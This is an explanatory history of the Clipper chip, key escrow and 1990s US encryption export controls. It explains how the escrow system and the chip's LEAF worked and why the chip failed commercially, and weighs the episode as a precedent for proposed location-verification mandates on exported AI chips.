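# The Clipper chip and 1990s US encryption export controls as a precedent for mandates on AI chips

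## Encryption, wiretapping and export law before the Clipper chip

The Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993, encrypted telephone calls while the government kept the means to recover each chip's key. Almost nobody bought it. During the 1990s the government also limited the strength of the encryption that American companies could sell abroad, and it dropped most of those limits in 2000. Both episodes are being debated again because some members of Congress want controls on the AI chips that American companies export. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, would require a way to verify where those chips are, possibly a signal from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Opponents of built-in controls cite Clipper. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches.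 No Spyware*, by Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, calls Clipper a "debacle" and warns that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". The dispute is over whether a control found only in American-designed chips would drive buyers to suppliers that American law does not bind.

An AI chip is a data-centre processor that trains and runs large AI models. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) that checks or enforces a rule about where the chip may be or how its owner may use it. Whether Clipper is a valid warning about such mechanisms depends a good deal on what officials feared in 1993 and what the law already allowed them to do about it.

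### Keys and ciphers

Encryption turns a readable message into one that looks like noise. A cipher is the procedure for doing this, and a key is the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt the message. Two people who share a key can read each other's messages. The cipher can be public, because an eavesdropper who knows it still needs the key to read them.

An encrypting telephone converts speech into digits and encrypts them with a session key, which the two phones use for one call and then discard. Anyone tapping the line records gibberish, and the phone company cannot decrypt it because it never had the key.

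Even if the cipher has no flaw, the eavesdropper can try every key. How long that takes depends on the key length, measured in bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer, so it has 65,536 times as many, about 72 quadrillion.

The protection a 40-bit or 56-bit key gave depended on how fast a computer could try keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched for a 40-bit key on a single $83,000 graphics computer, at about 830,000 keys a second. Trying them all would have taken 15 days, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study of encryption policy that Congress had asked for. Trying every 56-bit key on the same machine would have taken roughly 2,700 years. But a key search can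 be split among machines, so a thousand such computers, costing $83 million, would have finished in under three years, and chips designed for the job would have been faster. In the early 1990s, therefore, a 56-bit key protected data from a hobbyist or a business rival, but perhaps not from a rich government.

Both phones need the same session key, and for a long time the hard part was getting it to them. Somebody had to deliver the key to each end beforehand by a safe route, which is practical for an embassy but not for a customer calling a company for the first time.

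In 1976 two researchers at Stanford, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for strangers to agree on a key over a line that anyone can tap. A toy version shows how it works:

- The callers agree openly on two numbers, say 3 and 17.
- The first caller picks a secret number, 6, raises 3 to the sixth power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, which is 15.
- The second caller picks 7, does the same with the seventh power, and sends 11.
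- The first caller raises 11 to the sixth power and takes the remainder after dividing by 17. The second does this with 15 and the seventh power. Both get 8, and 8 is their key.

The answers agree because both callers have in effect raised 3 to the power of 6 times 7. The eavesdropper has seen 3, 17, 15 and 11, but neither secret. Anyone can find the secrets by trial when the numbers are this small, but nobody in the 1990s had a practical way to do it with numbers hundreds of digits long. This family of methods is called public-key cryptography. It also provides digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message.

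### The end of the government monopoly

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own communications, largely dominated cryptography. A small commercial market existed, but the best techniques were secret, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). Public-key cryptography, which came out of universities, weakened the NSA's dominance, as did the government's own actions.

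In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, later renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed a public cipher for unclassified government data and recommended it to businesses too. IBM had developed the underlying technology. The cipher, which used a 56-bit key, became a federal standard in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

IBM's original version of DES had a 128-bit key. The NSA advised on the changes to the cipher, including the shorter key, so critics suspected the agency of weakening it or hiding a trapdoor in it. The shorter key did weaken DES considerably, other things being equal. But some of the NSA's other suggestions seem to have strengthened it against a form of attack that few people outside the agency knew about at the time, and a congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely.

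Businesses adopted DES anyway. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it. The agency then announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and would instead promote classified designs, sealed in hardware and incompatible with DES. Banks had already paid for DES equipment, and the cost of switching alarmed them. Partly because of this dispute, Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made NIST responsible for civilian standards. NIST renewed DES in 1988. In hindsight, the episode looks similar to Clipper, because in both cases the NSA offered secret hardware to customers who already had a public cipher they liked.

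The NSA also failed to restrain academic research on cryptography. An NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a conference talk by Hellman and his Stanford colleagues might break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers, and the talk went ahead. The agency imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, but the government later lifted it. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal restraints on publication, but the committee recommended only that authors voluntarily submit papers for review. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, call the whole effort a dramatic failure. Diffie co-invented the key exchange described above, and Susan Landau is a mathematician and historian of the subject. They say officials soon realised that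 they could not control research but could still control deployment, meaning which products reached the market.

### What the FBI and the NSA feared

The FBI was concerned about losing wiretaps. State and federal judges approved about 1,000 wiretap orders a year, and each order caught about 2,500 conversations, according to the National Research Council's *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information* (1996). These were a tiny share of telephone traffic, but police valued them highly because a recording gives a jury the defendant's own words, whereas an informant may have a criminal record or a deal with the prosecutor. The FBI could also cite an investigation of Pentagon fraud that relied heavily on wiretaps and led to 65 convictions.

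The speed of decryption also mattered. James Kallstrom, an FBI official, told Congress in 1994 that agents often had to decrypt a call in real time to prevent a crime. A cipher that took a week to break would be about as bad for that purpose as one that nobody could break.

However, the threat was mostly in the future. As late as 1996, the National Research Council could find no sign that encrypted calls had caused police significant trouble. Criminals mostly used the same equipment as the public, who did not encrypt their calls. Critics also noted that most wiretap orders concerned drugs and gambling, and that none in 1988 concerned arson, explosives or weapons, even though the FBI talked about terrorist bombs. Officials worried that encryption might become common. In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a phone that encrypted calls with DES, the first encrypting phone marketed by a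 major corporation. Part of Clipper's purpose was to prevent a mass market in such phones.

The NSA intercepted foreign communications and needed no American warrant for those wholly outside the country. Some foreign governments already used ciphers it could not break, and no American export rule could stop the major powers from making their own. If encryption spread, the agency stood to lose the rest of the world's traffic, most of which was unencrypted.

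Even weak encryption would make bulk interception more expensive, as an example from the National Research Council shows. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is worth reading, that intercepting a message costs *X*, and that decrypting one costs *Y*. If the agency can tell which message is interesting before decrypting anything, it pays 1,000*X* + *Y* for each useful message. If everybody encrypts, it must decrypt all 1,000 to find the one, and it pays 1,000*X* + 1,000*Y*. Decryption costs rise a thousandfold, however weak the cipher. Diffie and Landau add that interception equipment must select messages to record within a fraction of a second. While encryption is rare, it marks a message as interesting, but the sorting begins to fail once even a few per cent of traffic is encrypted.

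This explains why the NSA cared so much about ordinary commercial software. Encryption turned on by default in an office program could do more damage to its intelligence collection than a better cipher in one foreign ministry. It also explains what the agency wanted from export controls. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would spread and that they would collect less in the long run, so the controls were meant to delay this. The controls also gave officials early knowledge of new products and some influence over their design, because a company that wanted an export licence had to show the government what its product could do. Since the aim was to delay strong encryption, its eventual spread does not by itself prove that the controls failed.

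### The law in 1992

Anyone within the United States could legally use any cipher, with a key of any length. Companies could sell encryption to any domestic buyer, and importing it was also legal. According to Diffie and Landau, nobody ever seriously tried to get Congress to regulate domestic use.

The State Department controlled encryption exports through the US Munitions List, the register of goods that the government treats as arms. Exporters generally needed a licence from the department for any country except Canada, and the NSA advised on the licences. The controls covered software and chips as well as whole machines. Officials applied them even to products that contained no encryption but had a socket where a user could add it.

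The munitions label put encryption exports under the State Department, whose licensing rules were much stricter than the Commerce Department's rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both military and civilian uses. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds to refuse, and could be challenged before a judge. It also had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get a comparable product from suppliers outside the reach of American rules. The State Department had no deadline, could refuse on grounds as broad as the national interest, and did not have to defend its decision in court. It was also free to ignore foreign availability.

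Even when the government approved an export, licensing could be a nuisance for ordinary businesses. The White House conceded in February 1994 that a licence could take weeks and that each shipment might need a separate one. Licences also had to name the final customer, and manufacturers that sold through dealers often did not know who that was.

The export controls had gaps, some of them deliberate. Banks could buy American encryption of any strength for money transactions, because the government wanted the financial system to be safe. The Commerce Department handled products that only checked identities or detected tampering. American-controlled firms abroad could usually get licences for their own use. From 1992, a deal with the software industry made it easier to export mass-market programs with keys of 40 bits or fewer.

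The export rules also affected encryption sold in the United States, where in theory it was unrestricted. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everybody else was expensive, and it made it obvious to foreign customers that they were getting the inferior product. Many companies therefore had reason to sell one weak version everywhere. Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to value the export rules at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign one.

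### Two policies

The Clipper chip and the export limits were separate policies. Clipper relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a user's key so that authorities can obtain it. The NSA developed the idea to meet the needs of law enforcement. NIST's *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994) suggests that the agency had been working on it since about 1989, some three years before AT&T announced its phone. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented Clipper as a "voluntary program", and no law required private buyers to choose it. The export limits were older and compulsory, and mainly served foreign intelligence.

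The government linked key escrow to export controls through licensing. In February 1994 it announced that companies could export products containing the escrow chip to most countries, although the chip's cipher had an 80-bit key, twice the length allowed in exported mass-market software under the 1992 deal. *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, by Diffie and Landau, describes Clipper as a proposed compromise in which industry could sell strong encryption to foreigners if the government could get at the keys. The offer was useful to industry only while export limits stayed strict, so officials who wanted escrow had a reason to keep them strict.

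Because of this distinction, the two failures are evidence of different things. The Clipper phone was an optional product, and Americans who chose not to buy one could still legally buy DES equipment. Foreign companies that rejected American software may not have objected to escrow, and may just have wanted a longer key than the seller was allowed to export.

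## How the Clipper chip worked, 1992 to 1994

### AT&T's encrypting telephone

The TSD-3600, the encrypting phone that AT&T announced in 1992, was a small white box that plugged in between the handset and base of an ordinary telephone. If both people on a call had one, pressing a button encrypted the call. Matt Blaze, who was a young cryptographer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when the phone was announced, recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the original model turned speech into 4,800 bits a second and encrypted them with DES.

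The two boxes agreed on a session key by the Diffie-Hellman method, using 768-bit numbers. An attacker who controls the line can defeat that method by agreeing on a different key with each caller and relaying the conversation between them. Each box therefore displayed a four-character code computed from its key. The callers read their codes to each other, and if the codes differed, an attacker was intercepting the call.

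The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain heavily censored copies of some of the government's internal papers about this product, and published them in *The Clipper Papers*. In November 1992 Attorney General William Barr recused himself and left FBI director William Sessions to deal with AT&T. By December the FBI wanted AT&T to put the NSA's new chip into the second phase of production, which was due to begin in February.

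President Bush was about to leave office. In the FBI memo *Use of the Clipper Chip in AT&T TSD 3600* (23 December 1992), an official named J. R. Davis suggested that Sessions make a last effort to get approval from Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser. Davis also saw a risk in going ahead under Bush, because Clinton's officials might disown the plan to avoid controversy if news of an "exploitable" chip came out before they had approved it.

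In a February 1993 briefing for George Tenet of the National Security Council staff, Sessions proposed that the government buy 9,000 of the DES boxes at about $1,000 each, or about $9 million in total. AT&T was due to finish making 10,000 of them by 1 April, according to Sessions (1993), in *Clipper Encryption*. The money would most likely come from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets. Sessions had a use for the boxes because federal, state and local police needed secure phones for drug investigations, and the FBI was paying about $2,000 each for the existing kind.

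The order was also AT&T's reward for changing the cipher. According to Blaze, the government had promised to buy a significant quantity of Clipper boxes in return. AT&T recalled the DES model and announced the Clipper version, the TSD-3600-E, on the day the government announced the chip. AT&T also made an export model with a 40-bit key, according to Crypto Museum's *AT&T TSD-3600-E*.

### From announcement to standard

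President Clinton signed the order for Clipper on 15 April 1993, and the White House announced it the next day. In the White House's *Presidential Directive Authorizing the Clipper Initiative* (1993), Clinton directed the Attorney General to "request" that makers of encrypting communications hardware install the chip. He also directed her to buy devices with forfeiture money and find organisations to hold the keys. He ordered officials not to conceal the government's access from the public, and told the Commerce Department to write a federal standard within six months.

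The standard took almost ten months. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, published a proposal in July 1993, and the Commerce Secretary approved the Escrowed Encryption Standard on 4 February 1994. It covered unclassified voice, fax and computer data on the telephone system. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) describes its use as "totally voluntary", for federal agencies as well as private buyers. In practice, the standard let agencies buy escrowed devices without formally waiving the DES standard.

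NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) refers to the cipher, Skipjack, and to the method of giving police access, but the specifications of both were secret, so an engineer could not build a Clipper chip from the published text. A manufacturer that wanted the specifications needed a security clearance and an agreement with the NSA.

### Making the chip and splitting its key

VLSI Technology fabricated the chips, and a California company, Mykotronx, designed and programmed them. The chips came off the production line identical. Mykotronx then wrote three numbers into each one, in a way that allowed the numbers to be entered only once:

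- a serial number, different for every chip
- an 80-bit unit key, also different for every chip
- an 80-bit family key, the same in every chip

The chip encrypted each call with a session key, then encrypted the session key with its own unit key, so anyone who had a chip's unit key could recover its session keys and listen to its calls. Anyone with a complete list of unit keys could have listened to calls on every Clipper phone in the country. Sessions warned Tenet that the police would lose access if the list were lost, and that anybody else could gain access if it leaked. The government responded by splitting each unit key into two shares and giving them to separate organisations, the escrow agents.

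The splitting used an operation on bits, exclusive-or. Given two bits, exclusive-or yields 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Suppose that the unit key has only four bits and is 1011. The programmers draw a random first share, say 0110, and combine it with the key to get the second:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Unit key | 1 0 1 1 |
| First share (random) | 0 1 1 0 |
| Second share (exclusive-or of the two rows above) | 1 1 0 1 |

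Combining the two shares by the same rule gives back 1011. But an agent who holds only 0110 knows no more about the key than somebody who has no share. The other share could be any of 16 values, and each would produce a different key. For example, 0000 would make the key 0110, and 0001 would make it 0111. All 16 keys are equally likely. The same is true for the agent who holds 1101.

Because the key was split with exclusive-or, either agent acting alone would still have had to search all 80 bits. If the key had simply been cut in half, an agent with the first 40 bits would have needed to search only the other 40, which the MIT student's single computer could do.

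The programming took place in a vault at Mykotronx's plant in Torrance. Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown computer scientist who became one of Clipper's main academic defenders, described the original plan in *The Clipper Chip* (Denning, 1993) a few days after the announcement. A representative of each escrow agent would enter the vault and type a random 80-bit seed into a laptop. The laptop would use both seeds to encrypt each chip's serial number and take two shares from the result, whose exclusive-or would be the unit key. The representatives would program about 300 chips in a session and each leave with a disk of shares. The laptop might then be destroyed.

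Under that plan, the seeds and serial numbers determined the unit keys, so anyone who later got both seeds could recompute every unit key from that session. Denning and Smid's *Key Escrowing Today* describes the working system as of June 1994, which was better in this respect. (Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST.) A workstation mixed the two seeds with whatever the officers typed on its keyboard during the session. It used the mixture to generate a random unit key and a random first share for each chip, then computed the second share by exclusive-or, as in the example above.

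Before writing the shares to floppy disks, the workstation also encrypted them with a key that required a number from each escrow agent, so no agent could read its own share alone. Officers carried the disks in numbered, tamper-evident packages to safes that took two people to open. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

In February 1994 it became public that the Attorney General had chosen NIST and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division as escrow agents. Denning had written that one or both agents might be independent of the government, but both were part of the executive branch, as was the Justice Department, which sponsored the system. Splitting the keys protected people well against a thief or a corrupt employee at one agency, but less well against an administration willing to misuse both.

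The split also did not protect a key from the beginning, because the workstation held each whole unit key while programming the chip. When a member of the public complained that the chip did not truly enforce two-party control, NIST conceded that its designers had not aimed for that and said that administrative procedures would enforce it instead.

### One call

When a caller with a Clipper box presses the button, the boxes at the two ends agree on an 80-bit session key by the Diffie-Hellman method and display their four-character codes. The Clipper chip has no part in this step. Each box then passes the session key to its chip, which prepares to encrypt.

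Before the conversation can start, each chip has to produce a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. This is the 128-bit block from which a wiretapper with the right keys can recover the session key. The chip first encrypts the session key under its own unit key. To the result it attaches its serial number and a checksum, a short number that the receiving chip can use to detect tampering. Then it encrypts the whole block again, this time under the family key. Written as a formula:

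LEAF = E_F( E_U(K), N, C )

Here K is the session key, U the unit key, N the serial number, C the checksum and F the family key. E with a subscript means encryption under the key in the subscript.

| Part of the LEAF | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, encrypted under the unit key | 80 | Gives the police the key to this call, if they have the unit key |
| Serial number | 32 | Shows which unit key they need |
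| Checksum | 16 | Lets the receiving chip reject a false LEAF |

The family key hid the chip's serial number from ordinary eavesdroppers, who could otherwise have seen which device was calling. Anyone in the government who had the family key could read the serial number without asking the escrow agents, but they also needed that chip's unit key to learn the session key.

The box sends the LEAF down the line with a second number, the initialization vector, which sets the starting point for encryption. The receiving chip already has the session key, so it needs no information from the LEAF to decrypt the call, but it will not decrypt until it has accepted the LEAF. This check is meant to stop people from using the government's cipher without sending a LEAF that the police can use.

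The receiving chip has the family key, so it can remove the outer layer, but it cannot open the inner layer to check that the right session key is inside because it does not have the sender's unit key. It has to rely on the checksum, which depends on the session key and the initialization vector, both of which it has.

Blaze worked out much of this in 1994 without seeing the secret specification. The NSA had given him sample computer cards containing Capstone, a more advanced chip that included Clipper's functions, and he tested which LEAFs they would accept. The cards rejected a LEAF if he changed any one of its 128 bits, and they rejected a genuine LEAF left over from an earlier session key. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, and Blaze found he could get a useless LEAF accepted by trying enough different LEAFs.

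The designers were most concerned about a rogue device that could communicate with compliant Clipper phones. Denning and Smid acknowledged that two people who both wanted to evade the police could use some other encryption, which no checksum would prevent.

Once both chips have accepted a LEAF, they encrypt the digitised speech with Skipjack, using the same session key in both directions. NIST added the single-key requirement to the standard after a member of the public asked about access to both sides of a conversation. With two session keys, investigators would have needed legal authority for both callers' chips to hear both sides of the call.

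### The secret cipher

The NSA designed the Skipjack cipher, which encrypts 64 bits at a time, as DES does. Skipjack scrambles each block in 32 rounds, while DES uses 16. Its 80-bit key is 24 bits longer than DES's, so there are about 16.8 million times as many possible keys. Blaze writes that the NSA designed the escrow system in a hurry after learning of AT&T's plans. But the standard cites a secret NSA report on Skipjack dated May 1991, which fits NIST's indication that the work had begun earlier.

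Keeping Skipjack secret was essential to the escrow scheme. If the NSA had published it, any programmer could have written a version that produced no LEAF, and the government would have given the public a strong cipher without escrow access. The need for secrecy is also why Clipper was a chip rather than software. NIST said that secure software versions had been difficult to devise, because software is easy to change, while a chip could be built to resist attempts to open it and copy the design.

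NIST estimated that specialised laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million would need one to four years to defeat the chip's protections. Those protections were probably adequate against most criminals, but one to four years was a short time for a secret on which a national system depended, and a foreign government or a large company could easily have afforded the attempt.

Secrecy made it hard for buyers to trust the cipher, so the government invited five outside experts to examine it. Their July 1993 report, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, found no significant risk that Skipjack had a trapdoor or that any known method could break it. The panel also estimated that it would take 36 years for the cost of breaking Skipjack to fall to what breaking DES cost then, according to official questions and answers that a civil-liberties lawyer forwarded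 to a mailing list (Godwin (1994), in *clipper_q-and-a.txt (fwd)*). The figure follows if the cost of computing halves every 18 months, because Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than DES's and each extra bit requires one halving.

Buyers still had to trust five people the government had chosen, one of whom worked for AT&T. But the panel seems to have been right about the cipher's strength. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, after the government had given up on Clipper, and outside cryptographers have not found a practical way to break the full version.

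### One wiretap

Denning and Smid describe what investigators were supposed to do when a suspect used a Clipper phone:

1. They take a court order to the telephone company, which sends the suspect's calls to a monitoring site over a leased line.
2. If a call seems to be encrypted, they feed it into a Decrypt Processor, a PC with a special circuit board. This machine already holds the family key. It decrypts the LEAF from each end of the call and displays the serial numbers of the two chips.
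3. They send both escrow agents a certificate that gives the legal authority for the wiretap, its duration, the serial number of the suspect's chip and the serial number of the Decrypt Processor. A government lawyer separately confirms that the wiretap is authorised.
4. Two officers from each escrow agent bring the encrypted shares to the monitoring site on disks. They check that they have the right Decrypt Processor, load the disks and type in the date on which the authority expires.
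5. The machine decrypts the two shares and combines them by exclusive-or, which gives the unit key. With the unit key it decrypts the session key from the LEAF, and with the session key it decrypts the conversation.
6. By the time the court order expires, the investigators tell the machine to erase the unit key. Both escrow agents receive a confirmation, and if it does not arrive they notify the Justice Department.

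Steps 3 and 4 did not have to be repeated for every call. Each call had a new session key, but the unit key never changed, so once the machine had the unit key, it could decrypt later calls almost as they happened, as well as recordings made while the officers were on their way. After the initial delay, this met the FBI's demand for real-time access. The designers hoped to cut the delay to two hours by sending the shares electronically. As of June 1994, the escrow agents had not released any shares for a real wiretap.

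Because the unit key never changed, a 30-day court order also gave investigators a key that could decrypt the phone's calls for its whole life. One industry organisation pointed out that disclosing the unit key would expose everything the device had ever encrypted or ever would, and that a different design could prevent this. NIST replied that the first chips had no such technical controls but that later ones might. Until then, the time limit depended on officials erasing the key when required and on audit records that would reveal any failure to do so.

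With the unit key for one suspect's chip, police could also decrypt both sides of the suspect's conversations, including the words of people who were not under suspicion. An ordinary wiretap captures both sides too, so Clipper did not expand police access in this respect.

### The official case

The government had a reasonable argument for Clipper. It offered the public a stronger cipher than DES, in a device that cost about half as much as the secure phones officials used. People whose calls had been open to any eavesdropper would gain real protection against business rivals and thieves. Their calls would remain open only to government agencies, which already had the right to tap phones with legal authorisation.

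The White House said that the chip gave the police "no new authorities" to listen to private conversations. Investigators would still need a court order or one of the other authorisations in the wiretap statutes. They would also have to satisfy two escrow agents and leave records at both, which would make a Clipper call harder to tap than an unencrypted one, though far easier than a call encrypted by the original TSD-3600.

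Exports were the main attraction for industry. In April 1993 the White House expected only to grant case-by-case licenses to American companies that wanted to protect their own communications abroad. Under the looser terms of February 1994, manufacturers could sell escrowed products to most foreign buyers after an initial review, if those buyers accepted that the US government would hold the keys.

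The case for the chip was weakest in its answer to the objection that criminals would not use it. When 20 individuals and an industry organisation raised this objection, NIST replied that the administration wanted to encourage widespread use of escrow devices and so make strong encryption broadly available and affordable. This does not really address the objection unless we assume that criminals mostly use the same phones as everyone else. Even then, escrowed phones would help the police only if they displaced other phones with encryption.

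On 19 February 1993 Sessions sent Tenet a second briefing, *Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), prepared by a group from the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department. The briefing stated that technical solutions would work only if they were built into all encryption products, and that ensuring this would require legislation. Two months later the White House presented Clipper as voluntary. When asked whether it might restrict other encryption by law, the White House called this "a fundamental policy question" for a later review.

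The administration announced the outcome of the review in February 1994. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) said that any American could buy and use any type of encryption product and that the administration did not intend to change this. This was an important assurance for people who feared that Clipper was a first step towards a ban. It also meant that the government was going ahead without the legislation that its own working group had considered necessary. The government could encourage adoption through its own purchases and export licences, but otherwise buyers had to choose Clipper on its merits.

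## Why almost nobody bought the Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

### How many phones AT&T sold

AT&T was the only company that ever sold a complete product built around the Clipper chip. By early 1996 it had sold 10,000 to 15,000 units of the TSD-3600, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which cites AT&T's product literature and one of its staff. Sales of Clipper itself were lower, because the total covers four models and only two of them contained the chip:

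- Model C had only the Clipper chip, and its buyers were mainly US government customers.
- Model S had Clipper and two ciphers of AT&T's own.
- Model P had the two AT&T ciphers and no Clipper chip.
- Model F had only the weaker AT&T cipher, which the company could export.

If the government bought all 9,000 boxes it planned to buy, everybody else bought a total of between 1,000 and 6,000 units across all four models in about three years. Garfinkel (1995) reported in *Big Brother Calling*, a product review for Wired magazine, that AT&T described its customers as mostly federal, state and local governments.

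The fate of the government's phones is less certain. In *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a note to a photograph of the phone's circuit board, Blaze writes that most of them sat unopened in storage for over ten years. He cites no document for this, so it is best treated as a recollection.

In February 1994 Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which was running a petition against the chip, gave a much larger figure of 70,000 anticipated Clipper purchases, without saying who the buyers would be (CPSR 1994). The figure probably referred to e-mail rather than phones. Two months earlier Tenney (1993), in *Clipper Chip news*, had passed on a report that the NSA wanted 70,000 Skipjack units for unclassified government e-mail. Those would have been computer cards containing Capstone, the more advanced chip that Blaze tested. By 1995 the NSA was seeking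 750,000 such cards for a Defense Department messaging system. These were requests to suppliers, not deliveries. Still, they suggest that escrowed encryption could reach a large scale where one institution chose it for all its staff, whereas AT&T had to persuade its customers one pair at a time.

### A $1,300 box that needed a second box

The TSD-3600 cost $1,295 in 1995 and was useless unless the person at the other end had one too, so two people who wanted a private conversation had to spend about $2,600.

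The Clipper chip accounted for little of the phone's price. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* lists the chip at $16 unprogrammed and $26 programmed, which is about 2% of the phone's retail price. According to a February 1993 briefing paper obtained by EPIC, AT&T had told the government that the box would cost about the same with either DES or Clipper inside. So escrow did not make the phone noticeably more expensive than the product it replaced.

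Clipper compared much worse with software. Blaze argues that by the 1990s a company could often add encryption to a product with a few more lines of code, at almost no extra cost per copy. Clipper had to stay in hardware, which made encryption expensive again just as it was becoming cheap. Blaze thinks the market would have refused it for that reason even if everyone had trusted the government. In June 1994, NIST told the Senate that research into a software version of escrow would take at least two or three years (NIST 1994). Only one company was manufacturing the chip at the time, though a second might start production by early 1996.

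For telephone calls, though, software was mostly a future competitor when Clipper came out. Nautilus, a free-standing program for encrypting conversations between two PCs, dates from 1995, according to the archive of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Software therefore better explains why Clipper had no long-term prospects than why the phones sold badly in 1993 and 1994.

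A simpler explanation is that few people wanted an encrypting phone in those years. Stephen Walker, a former NSA employee who ran a computer-security company, told a Senate subcommittee in May 1994 that very few people would want one even at $50. Walker (1994) said households would not bother, and any that did would find few people to talk to. Businesses would buy some for their executives and leave routine calls unprotected. NIST largely agreed, telling the Senate that demand for encryption had been limited and that government purchases made up most of the market.

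Sales of AT&T's other models support Walker's view. The company began shipping DES phones on loan in January 1993, promising something better in April, but the Clipper chips were not ready by then. In August AT&T quietly introduced a version with its own ciphers and no escrow, so buyers could choose an AT&T phone without Clipper. If escrow had been the main thing keeping buyers away, the models without it should have sold well, but all four models together sold at most 15,000 units.

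Phones with the alternative ciphers are an imperfect comparison because those ciphers were proprietary, so buyers could not check them either, and the exportable one had a key of only 40 bits. Some privacy activists were also planning to boycott AT&T altogether. Still, we cannot conclude from the sales figures that customers wanted the phone and rejected the chip. People who cite Clipper as a case of buyers rejecting a government back door tend to leave this out.

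### Trust

The comments people sent the government are better evidence of distrust. NIST received 320 comments on the proposed standard in 1993: 22 from government organisations, 22 from industry organisations and 276 from individuals. NIST reported that nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history of the encryption disputes, puts the number of favourable comments at two.

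EFF collected 225 of the 298 non-government comments by e-mail and forwarded them to NIST, and more than 80% of the responses from industry and individuals repeated points that EFF had made. The counts for individuals therefore largely reflect the reach of EFF's campaign. The 22 industry organisations are a more useful sample because they included large computer companies and four trade associations.

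| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| The government had not announced the details of the escrow system | 19 | 213 |
| The cipher was secret | 15 | 193 |
| Escrow might infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| The standard would make US firms less competitive abroad | 8 | 28 |
| The government should guarantee that this was not a first step to banning other encryption | 5 | 200 |
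| The standard met no user's need | 4 | 17 |
| Criminals were unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 |

Industry mostly complained that it could not inspect what it was being asked to adopt. Only one industry organisation and six individuals said outright that the government could not be trusted to run the escrow system, although others doubted that a government agency could be an independent keyholder. NIST answered that the choice of keyholders was up to the Attorney General and outside the scope of a technical standard. That was procedurally correct, but it did not help companies decide whether to buy the chip.

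Other opposition depended less on EFF's mailing list. In May 1993 a trade association of 26 large computer companies, including AT&T, criticised the plan's economics. In January 1994 more than three dozen cryptographers and privacy experts, including Diffie and Hellman, asked the president to drop the plan. Minnesota passed a law in May 1994 banning the use of Clipper to encrypt medical records.

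The only opinion poll that people still cite, a survey of 1,000 Americans by Yankelovich Partners for Time magazine and CNN, appeared in March 1994. Two-thirds said that protecting the privacy of phone calls was more important than preserving the ability of the police to conduct wiretaps. Time (1994) also reported, "When informed about the Clipper Chip, 80% said they opposed it." Most respondents had probably never thought about the chip before the interviewer described it, and a description that stressed kidnappers and court orders might have produced a different number. The poll is good evidence that the idea was unpopular when explained, but poor evidence about sales, since hardly any respondents would have bought an encrypting phone of any kind.

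AT&T seems to have thought that the chip would not attract customers. AT&T did not hide Clipper, but its sales literature did not feature it, so customers would have had to know to ask. In *Response to NAS Crypto Questions*, Shostack (1994) is scathing about a pair of the phones he saw demonstrated at a hackers' conference. He noticed that the documentation never mentioned Clipper but disclaimed responsibility if the government, or anyone else, tapped the customer's phone.

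The government might have been able to overcome some of the distrust. Walker was convinced that Skipjack was a very good cipher, and he believed that reasonable procedures could protect the keys. He thought most Americans would accept escrow if Congress established it by law and the courts held the keys. In mid-1994, the administration was looking for alternative keyholders outside the cabinet departments. Walker did not oppose escrow itself, and his company later offered its own escrow system.

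None of this would have done much to reassure a foreign buyer, since an American court was as foreign to them as the US Treasury. The Senate asked NIST why anyone abroad would want the chip. NIST replied that a few governments might, if they lacked the skill to make their own ciphers and worried more about neighbours, terrorists or domestic opponents than about the United States. It did not expect them to be a major market and had more hope of private customers. Its example was a pay-television distributor, which needs to keep out viewers who have not paid and does not much care whether the US government can decrypt its broadcasts. Others might buy the chip to talk to American businesses that used it.

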